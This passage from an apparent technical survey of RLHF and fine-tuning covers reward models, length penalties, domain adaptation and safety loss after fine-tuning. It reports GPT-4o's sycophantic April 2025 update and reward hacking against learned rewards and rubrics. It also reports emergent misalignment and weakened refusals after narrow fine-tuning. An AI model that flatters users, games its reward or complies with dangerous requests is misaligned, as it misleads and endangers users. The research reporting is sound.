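| Rufus-Air, after RLHF | 89.1 | 53.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's own release | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 74.5 | 61.5 |

Creative writing scores rose more than hard-prompt scores but were still 7 points below those of the GLM developer's own release, which was built on the same base model. Chang and colleagues note that they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style. Other skills barely changed. Precise instruction following rose from 80.0 to 80.7 on IFBench, and no benchmark they monitored changed by more than 1.3 points.

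One aim of this stage was to make the answers less harmful, but the report includes no safety benchmark to show whether it did. The team also tracked scores on Arena-Hard prompts during the run and then reported results on the same benchmark, so the gains may look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

### Why a reward model from another lineage worked

Rufus-Air's policy descends from GLM and its reward model from Qwen. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, reward models from a different lineage than the policy's gave disappointing results. Rufus-Air succeeded despite this mismatch, and the report doesn't test any of the several possible explanations.

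GRPO has no critic, so it would avoid problems from a mismatched critic. NVIDIA's experience fits this explanation, since the company also trained Nano and Super with GRPO and a judge built on Qwen.

The lineages may also be less separate than they look. Several of Rufus-Air's SFT datasets contain answers written by Qwen models, including Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-OSS models wrote others, so the policy didn't learn only from Qwen. But the reward model's own training pairs came from many public sources, so it had probably seen text similar to much of what the policy produced.

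A third possibility is that the run was too short for the mismatch to matter. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29, when the policy had trained on about 22,000 prompts (768 per iteration), less than a third of those available.

Saying that the reward model worked is also a weaker claim here than in the PPO experiments, because Chang and colleagues compared the policy only with its own earlier checkpoint. Even Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models improved the policy, though by much less than matched ones. A reward model built on Chang and colleagues' SFT checkpoint might have done better still, perhaps on creative writing. For a team without preference data, Rufus-Air is good evidence that borrowing a reward model from another lineage can be worthwhile, but not that lineage is irrelevant.

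### Length penalties in use

All of these teams had to deal with length, and they disagreed about which answers to penalize.

In Nemotron 3 Nano's RLHF stage, most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the judge never read. NVIDIA doesn't count this as reward hacking, since the policy was spending more computation to write better answers, but chat prompts rarely needed it. Its remedy compares each answer's length with the others in its group:

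$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},\qquad R_i=R_i^{\text{base}}+0.5\,(w_i-\bar w)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\bar w$ is the group's average $w$. If four answers use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 reasoning tokens, their rewards change by +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. A second term of the same form applies to the length of the final answer. The answer with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest final text each get another 0.5 if their quality is in the top fifth of the group.

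Because the adjustment is relative, a hard prompt that needs long answers doesn't lower the whole group's reward. But the adjustments for the shortest and longest answers always differ by 0.5, even if the answers use 1,000 and 1,010 tokens. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

Other recipes use fixed thresholds. The last row of this table comes from *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which describes further training of that model on tasks written by experts.

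| Recipe | Answers penalized | Size of the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, chat | Those longer than average for their group | Up to 0.5 between shortest and longest, for reasoning and again for the final text |
| Rufus-Air, chat | Over-length ones with a positive score | Grows linearly with length |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, video questions | Correct ones with over 1,024 reasoning tokens | Up to 5% of the reward |
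| Expert-built tasks, following constraints | Those over 32,768 tokens that score no better than their group's average | Up to 0.25 |

Applying a length penalty to correct answers teaches the policy to prefer the shorter of two good ones. If the penalty applies only to weak answers, it discourages long failed attempts without penalizing long successful ones. Both rules need a way to tell good answers from bad, such as a verifiable reward or a comparison with the group's average reward.

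Rufus-Air's length penalty depends on the sign of a Bradley–Terry score, which has no natural zero. The same reward model gave chosen answers an average score of 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another. A rambling answer that scores −1 therefore avoids the penalty, while a better one that scores 3 is penalized. The policy's answers may have scored high enough that this mattered little. A team that copies the rule should check what share of its answers score below zero, or compare lengths within the group as NVIDIA did.

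### Where the stage comes

| Model | Reward for open-ended answers | Preference data or prompts | Place in training | Reported check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | No reward model; DPO instead | Model-written pairs, some judged by GPT | Before verifiable rewards | Gain from reinforcement learning with and without DPO first |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Judge trained from Qwen3-235B | HelpSteer3, Arena votes, synthetic safety data | Between two verifiable-reward stages | Public and internal tests of the judge |
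| Nemotron 3.5 Super | New version of Ultra's judge | Similar to Ultra's, plus new preference data | Alongside verifiable rewards, then in a separate teacher | Policy's results on an internal chat benchmark |
| Rufus-Air | Borrowed 8B scalar model | HH-RLHF prompts only | Last | Trial runs with different prompts; Arena-Hard v2 |

Chang and colleagues ran RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game, and they wanted to shorten the time the policy spends optimizing it. Instruction following also used an AI judge but came early, because the policy could already do most of what the judge rewarded and had little to gain from gaming it. They saw no serious reward hacking in that stage. They add that running RLHF last doesn't protect what the policy learned before, since every stage changes the same parameters.

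NVIDIA was more concerned about forgetting, so it mixed all of the verifiable tasks together in Nano's training. Training on one kind of task at a time had often damaged other skills in ways that later training couldn't repair. For Super, NVIDIA used the learned reward throughout the mixed stage and again by itself at the end. Bolt's RLHF came before its training on agent tasks, while Rufus-Air's came after.

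These accounts seem to conflict, because Rufus-Air was trained on one kind of task after another and mostly kept its skills. Its monitored scores usually stayed within about a point from stage to stage, although no single set of tests covered the whole pipeline. Filtering out prompts that were too easy or too hard may have helped, or the runs may have been too short to do much harm. Chang and colleagues say that their order worked, but that they had not shown it to be the best. Good models have come from at least four different arrangements, so a new team could reasonably start with whichever is simplest to run and measure every important skill after each stage.

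### A failure in deployment: GPT-4o in April 2025

Reports on open models describe releases that went well. The most detailed account of a failed release is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which concerns a closed model. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

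OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

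This can happen even when neither signal is faulty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings score them 0.2 and 1.0. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.52. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

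The update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behavior. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had just been trained to raise. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

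OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. An open-model team can adopt the same rules, and its mistakes are harder to undo. OpenAI replaced the faulty version for everyone in about a day, but a team that releases weights can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

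## Adapting the reward model to a domain

User ratings helped to mislead OpenAI about everyday conversation, and they are an even weaker guide in professional fields, where most users can't tell whether an answer is right. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians relabel 7,034 medical comparisons from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3. The physicians' labels matched the original ones only 60% to 64% of the time. Physicians also disagreed with each other about 30% of the time, so much of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement. The rest suggests that reward models trained on labels like the originals learn lay readers' preferences, which doctors don't always share.

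### Where general reward models fall short

A reward model can score high on a general benchmark and still judge poorly in a specific domain. Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 scores 93.1 on the original RewardBench, but *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) found that it picked the better counseling answer only 57.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat model it was built on, picked the better answer 80.1% of the time with a simple prompt. General preference training seems to have given the reward model preferences that conflict with good counseling.

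Rankings also change from field to field. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of legal answers in Chinese. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 scored 78.1% and the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 70.9%, though the Llama model ranks higher on general benchmarks. Language is probably part of the reason. A Llama 3.1 8B reward model from Malik and colleagues scored only 68.9% on law but 76.7% on the counseling strategies in *PRMB* (2026), the highest score among six leading models.

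Code is hard for a different reason. Judging a program can mean working out what it does when it runs. The generative reward model in *RM-OPD* (2026) averages 86.0% on math and 73.9% on code. Without a step that rebalances the domains during training, its code average was 3.4 points lower. About 70% of that difference comes from JudgeBench, where the scores correspond to 50 correct answers out of 73 with the step and 43 without it, so the step's true benefit is uncertain.

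### Training on domain pairs

The most direct remedy is to train on comparisons from the domain. For counseling, Zhang, Eack and Chen built a dataset in five steps:

1. They gathered 26,483 messages from people describing their problems, all from public sources.
2. For each message, they drew four chat models from a pool of 20 and had them answer as therapists.
3. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on seven principles, such as empathy and support for the client's autonomy. Experts in social work and psychiatry had helped to write the principles.
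4. They kept pairs whose average ratings differed by at least 1 point, which left 34,329 for training.
5. Two psychotherapists labeled 200 pairs. Their choices matched GPT-4o's 88.5% of the time on average.

Adding these pairs to a general dataset, HelpSteer2, improved a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without weakening its other skills. Its counseling score rose from 81.7% to 97.5%, and its RewardBench score from 86.6 to 87.2. But 97.5% is higher than the therapists' agreement with the labels, so the reward model has probably learned GPT-4o's ratings more than therapists' judgment. The counseling test was also fairly easy because it left out answers with similar ratings.

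Domain pairs often contain a shortcut, commonly length. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) trained models to prefer legal answers that stick to the supplied documents, or a refusal when the documents don't contain the answer. The 1,220 pairs came from only 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, by varying the documents and collecting answers from four models. The chosen and rejected answers differed in length, so a model could learn to judge by length instead. Adding length-balanced examples and general pairs about using documents raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points over the untrained model. The test had only 156 pairs, but a gain that large is well beyond chance.

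The general pairs helped even without legal data, and the trained models also improved on US legal tests. Much of what they learned was therefore how to check an answer against a document, which isn't specific to law. Training on broader legal preferences has worked less well, and Huang and colleagues report "limited and inconsistent gains" from it.

Expert labels are expensive, so some teams supplement them with pairs selected by a model. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes training a generative judge on human-calibrated examples, using it to select clear pairs, and then training a Bradley–Terry model on those pairs and human-labeled ones.

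### Merging weights

A team with few domain pairs can borrow knowledge from a model that someone has already fine-tuned for the domain. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, averaged the weights of such a model with those of a general reward model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{RM}}$$

The merged model's weights are a weighted average of the domain model's and the reward model's, where $\lambda$ is the domain model's share. If a weight is 0.40 in the domain model and 0.20 in the reward model, $\lambda=0.35$ gives 0.27. The scalar head comes from the reward model unchanged. Both models must descend from the same pretrained network for the averaging to make sense. The method needs only a small set of domain preference pairs, which are used to choose $\lambda$. Values between 0.2 and 0.5 worked best.

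Lin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the small set instead. These are their math results with Llama 2 7B:

| Reward model | RewardBench math | School math (GSM8K), best-of-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 68.2 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the small math set | 68.7 | 35.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath 7B | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH 7B | 85.2 | 40.5 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the small set but almost nowhere else. The best-of-16 gains are better evidence for merging than the RewardBench gains, because a reward model can identify the correct answers to RewardBench's math questions from their formatting. Merging with a coding model raised RewardBench's code score by 5.4 points but left best-of-16 results on a coding test unchanged at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues didn't train a policy with any merged model, and they tested only math and code, where programs can now supply much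 of the reward.

Merging could be more useful in medicine or law, but a domain model may add domain knowledge without improving judgment. LegalOne-8B, a specialized legal model, scored higher than Qwen3-8B with thinking off at judging answers about legal knowledge (83.5% to 75.5%), but lower at judging legal writing (54.8% to 71.4%). Teams that merge models should test each kind of task separately.

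### Supplying a reference answer or criteria

A generative reward model can also receive domain knowledge in its prompt. When Huang and colleagues included a reference answer, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, close to the 86.9% that Claude Opus 4.7 reached without one. On legal writing, two of the five judges they tested got worse with a reference answer. There are many good ways to draft an indictment, and a judge shown only one may score the others too low. Using this method in reinforcement learning also requires a reference answer for every training prompt.

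Cultural suitability is harder to reduce to one right answer. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each in its own language. It tests common knowledge, values, safety and language use, such as idioms. The reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four. Models generated the wrong answers from reference material that didn't fit the question. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, and the best scalar model, a 27B Skywork model, scored 73.0%.

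They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO and tested the policies on cultural tasks. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, explained less than 10%. With only 17 reward models, an observed 60% is compatible with a true figure between about 20% and 85%. GPT-4o also helped write CARB and graded two of the three cultural tests, which may have strengthened the correlation. CARB still predicted results much better than the general benchmarks did in Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs, which started from the same policy. This is most likely because CARB tests the same skill as the final evaluation, though the algorithm and the reward models also differed.

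CARB also tested which changes to an answer affect a reward model's score. Some edits changed the cultural facts, while others kept the facts but rephrased the text, translated it or removed the name of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed most when the facts changed. The weaker models' scores depended more on wording and language, so a policy could raise its score just by naming the right country.

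Their remedy is a judge that writes cultural criteria before comparing the answers. In training, it receives one reward for the right verdict and another if its criteria make that verdict more probable. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's CARB score from 62.6% to 78.8% and the 32B version's from 71.4% to 84.3%. A 7B RM-R1 judge retrained on the same data reached 75.5%, so most of the 7B model's improvement seems to come from the data, and about 3 points from the criteria.

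### User profiles

Criteria can also be specific to one person. Each item in *Personalized RewardBench* has a question, the user's past questions and two answers, one written to meet that user's criteria and the other to miss them. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject. Neither it nor the other general models saw the user's history. Human raters found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general, so the pairs don't completely isolate personal taste. This may be one reason the models beat guessing.

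Adding the user's raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. General reward models aren't trained on such input, and a list of old questions doesn't show what the user wants now. Using a separate model to turn the history into written criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

The benchmark's paper tests whether its rankings predict results, using six scalar reward models and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for two earlier personalized tests. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely by chance. These runs therefore don't establish that the new benchmark is a reliable way to choose a reward model for training, though it may well be the best of the three.

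### Expert rubrics

A rubric lets experts set the standard without labeling every answer. In ClinAlign, GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each medical question. One physician revised them and another checked the revision, repeating this until both agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. The project, including the relabeling, took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173. That averages about five minutes per question for three labels, a revision and a check, so some reviews were probably quick.

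Lyu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B to apply the rubrics. HealthBench tests models on realistic health conversations, with a language model grading their responses against physicians' criteria.

| Rubrics used as the reward | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 40.6 | 5.2 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 21.2 |
| Revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 |
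| Generated from 119 shared principles | 51.1 | 24.4 |
| Same, plus 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 |

Most of the gain on the hard questions came from the unrevised drafts. The team also distilled the physicians' edits into principles that a model could apply to new questions. With the principles and the extra questions, the HealthBench score of a 30B model with 3 billion active parameters rose from 46.8 to 59.5.

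A team can start with only about 100 expert-graded outputs. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from the investment company Vanguard, where a good search query depends on regulations and the firm's own terminology. The experts explain their grades, and the team turns the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, the team checks that a judge using the criteria ranks outputs as the experts did. The published experiment used a 1.7B model and general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't show how well the reward works in finance. *PRBench* (2025) offers a public collection of expert-written criteria for law and finance.

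The typical failure is a policy that learns to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a remedy, with experiments on medical questions. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) raises the same concern about its own AI judge and adds a statistical audit that doesn't rely on the judge.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some professional questions have checkable answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), the policy gets a reward for correctly labeling whether a scan is appropriate under published radiology criteria. *Fin-PRM* (2025) combines a check of the final answer to a financial question with the share of required concepts that the reasoning covers. An answer that mentions three of four required concepts gets 0.75 for coverage, but a policy could get the same score by naming concepts without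 using them.

Treatment decisions are only partly checkable. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, used the records of 950 patients. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, requests facts about a patient and then recommends a treatment. A judge compares its questions, recommendation and reasoning with what the patient's oncologist documented, and gives substantial credit for equivalent treatments. Training raised the policy's reward by 80%, which put it 19% above GPT-5.2's. However, GPT-5.2 had no training on this reward, and the comparison with an oncologist covered only a few cases. The records also show what one doctor did, which may not have been the best choice or the only good one.

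### Policies that experts judged

The best test of an adapted reward is whether experts prefer the policy it trains. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about hospital patients. They cut each patient's record at a random point and gave the policy only the earlier part. A language model with access to the whole record wrote the question and a rubric based on what the care team did next. Four physicians then compared answers without knowing which model had written them:

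| Trained 8B model against | Preferred on spine cases | Preferred on obesity cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons who judged the spine cases valued completeness, while the family doctors who judged the obesity cases wanted the conclusion first and fewer unnecessary tests. A single medical reward can therefore suit one specialty much better than another. Nagar and colleagues also merged the policy with its starting model after reinforcement learning, which raised its rubric score from 78.0% to 84.9%, so the physicians' preferences don't measure the effect of the reward alone.

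In counseling, Zhang, Eack and Chen used their 8B reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In each of several rounds, the policy generated eight answers to each message, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy was trained on that pair with DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 29% to 87%, or from 19% to 77% when the answers had to be similar in length. The two psychotherapists who had checked the dataset also compared 200 pairs of answers. They clearly preferred the trained policy overall, but found its longer answers less clear than GPT-4o's.

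Clinicians also preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 blinded cases in *ResidencyRL* (2026), but that model started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which isn't open. Such expert comparisons are harder to find in law and finance. *LexReward* (2026), for example, reports that its separate legal reward models for style, content and reasoning each improve the policy on their own dimension.

### A worked case: 2,000 domain pairs

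Suppose a team has an 8B model and 2,000 expert-labeled pairs. It splits the pairs by prompt, holding out 400 and leaving 1,600 for training. If the reward model is 70% accurate on the held-out pairs, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 65.5% to 74.5%.

If one of two reward models is right and the other wrong on 80 of the 400 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, and a convincing lead is about 4.4 points. Published differences give an idea of which choices that can settle:

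| Choice | Published difference | Would 400 pairs detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General pairs only, or general and domain pairs | 16 points (counseling, 8B) | Yes |
| Judge with or without a reference answer | 8 points (law, 14B) | Yes |
| Judge that writes cultural criteria, or RM-R1 trained on the same data | 3 points (culture, 7B) | Probably not |
| Thinking on or off | 1 point (law, 14B) | No |

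Small changes to the merge weight or the share of general data will usually fall in the last group. Trying many of them also inflates the best score. If ten candidates are equally good, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.4 points better than average by chance. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a gain of 3.9 points for the best of ten checkpoints, which was selected and scored on the same 81 prompts, so some of that gain is probably luck.

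For small choices, the team can use five-fold cross-validation on the other 1,600 pairs. It trains on four fifths of them, tests on the rest, and repeats this until every pair has been tested. At the same rate of disagreement, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, so a lead of 2.2 points begins to suggest a real difference. Each candidate needs five short training runs. The 400 held-out pairs remain unused until the final check.

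An accuracy of 70% may also be better than it looks. If the team's experts disagree as often as the ClinAlign physicians, even a perfect reward model would match a single expert's labels only 70% to 82% of the time. In that case, getting two more labels for each of the 400 test pairs would be more useful than testing more settings.

The team should run a general benchmark before and after adapting the reward model, because the domain pairs don't measure damage to other skills. The pairs also can't show whether a trained scalar model or a rubric judge will produce the better policy, since either could reward answers that grow too long. To find out, the team needs to do a short reinforcement learning run with each and have experts compare the two policies' answers to the same prompts. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a policy that wins 60 is probably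 better, but 54 wins could be due to chance.

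## Fine-tuning an aligned model for a task

A team that needs a model for one task often skips reward modeling and reinforcement learning. It downloads an open model that has already been through RLHF and fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples, such as customers' questions with good answers. The model gets better at the task, but it may also start to comply with dangerous requests it used to refuse, or lose the tone that RLHF gave it.

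### What the new loss leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ of the example answer to prompt $x$. This loss depends only on how probable the model makes the example answers. It has no preference signal and no KL term. If every example is a billing question, a model that refuses to help forge an invoice can have exactly the same loss as one that agrees to help, so nothing in the training protects the refusal.

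Fine-tuning may also remove refusals easily because they depend heavily on how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety would be harder to undo if training limited changes to the probabilities of a reply's first tokens. Task examples that all begin with a direct answer make a model less likely to open with a refusal. If a model opens with a refusal for 98% of dangerous requests and fine-tuning lowers the log odds of that opening by 4, the rate falls to 47%.

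*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how fine-tuning that starts out harmless can later damage a model's safety. Early updates can avoid the weights that safety depends on, but the curvature of the task's loss gradually steers training toward them. Under the theory's conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long would do 16 times the damage.

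### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning aligned models on common, harmless datasets weakened their safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. The models they tested are long out of date, and results on newer ones vary widely.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on two general instruction datasets. They repeated each run with five random seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. The rate rose substantially in every case, but it varied with the seed. After four epochs on one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. The paper describes the starting models as instruction-tuned, but its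 links lead to the pretrained versions, so some of the increase may come from pretrained models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned models that were already aligned. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with none of the 520 harmful instructions in the AdvBench test. After training on about 4,000 conversations between patients and doctors, it complied with 30% of them. Training on reasoning instead raised the rate to 4%, and training on code raised it to 2%. The same medical data raised Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's rate from 0.4% to 0.8%.

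In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found much smaller changes in most cases. They fine-tuned four instruct models on harmless datasets and chose the settings by task accuracy, as a real team would. The table shows the share of answers to 1,840 unsafe questions that Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety judge, marked as harmful.

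| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| School math | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Multiple-choice science | 6.5% | 35.8% |

The 35.8% is probably a measurement error. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered dangerous questions the same way, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A team that looked only at the safety score would have missed this and tried to fix the models' safety instead.

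Safety usually got worse in the first one or two epochs and then recovered, and both 8B models typically ended close to where they began. This doesn't fit a simple reading of the fourth-power law, which may describe only the early part of training. Measured safety also depended on the benchmark. After math training, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one and less safe on another.

It isn't clear why the medical conversations did so much more damage to Llama. The two studies used different judges and questions. The doctors in the training data answer whatever patients ask, which may teach a model to comply, but that wouldn't explain why Qwen changed so little. A team therefore can't conclude that its own model is still safe because the data looks harmless or because another model stayed safe.

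### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behavior can also make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025) that first showed this. Betley's team fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to suggest self-harm and express racist and sexist views in response to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o, though later work produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

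Kaczér and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by fine-tuning it on subtly harmful answers in four fields. An AI judge then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions. The rate rose from 0.1% before fine-tuning to 4% after training on insecure code, 20% after bad medical advice, 25% after bad legal advice and 26% after bad security advice. Training on good answers in the same fields produced rates between 0% and 1.3%. So the main danger for an ordinary team is a dataset with many unnoticed bad answers, rather than the narrowness of the task.

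*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment after fine-tuning varied between questions, and that the model's internal activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would become less aligned. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce a clearly better-aligned model at the same training loss.

Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reasoning models became increasingly misaligned during training with graders built to reward incorrect answers in a narrow field. Whether a domain reward model that only sometimes scores a wrong answer above a correct one has a similar effect is an open question.

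### Ability lost through RLHF

RLHF can itself damage what a model learned earlier. The R-Align judges, for example, improved a policy's chat but lowered its math scores. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked this loss, called the alignment tax, as they repeatedly fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on the answers that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

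Early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank adapters and several other remedies each reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging the weights of the model before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. This works the same way as merging a reward model with a domain model and takes no further training, so a team can try several mixing ratios in an afternoon. Replaying pretraining text during RLHF did worse on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, probably because the replayed text still covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

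Lin and colleagues also found that averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the other skills. They attribute this to early layers holding basic features, such as word meanings, that all tasks share. A refined version of the method therefore gives each third of the network its own mixing ratio, chosen to maximize the reward. On Zephyr 7B, a chat model trained with DPO, this version raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate in a chat test from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small but take almost no extra work.

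Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) later found a larger loss in calibration. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, they compared pretrained models with their released instruct versions on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They measured the calibration error of each model's confidence in its own answers.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, instruct | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, instruct |
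| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the instruct models became far too confident. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence RLHF caused.

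Averaging also helped here. For the two larger Gemma models, the best mixture beat the instruct model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by more than 4 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture with 70% weight on the instruct model cut the calibration error on GPQA from 0.32 to 0.07. Choosing the best mixture on the test itself inflates the accuracy gains, but this effect is too small to explain such a large change in calibration. However, mixing in the pretrained model also made the output more toxic.

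### Mixing in other examples and penalizing drift

For the team with a task dataset, the simplest precaution is to add general or safety examples to it. Another is to add a KL penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{aligned}})$$

With an adapter, the penalty needs no second copy of the model, because switching the adapter off restores the aligned one.

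Kaczér and colleagues tested both remedies on their four harmful datasets. The table averages the results over the four.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Harmful data, no remedy | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| With 5% general examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| With 5% general examples, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% |

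The selected examples were answers, excluding refusals, to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. Each figure comes from single training runs, so the differences among the three remedies are less certain than the large benefit all three showed.

The KL penalty kept answers coherent but sometimes blocked learning. On an invented algebra task that changed the meaning of symbols such as + and ×, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy without the penalty and 0% or 1% with it. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalty did no harm: the model scored 45% with it and 42% without. The penalty is therefore a risk mainly when the task contradicts what the model already does. Mixing in examples didn't hinder learning on either task.

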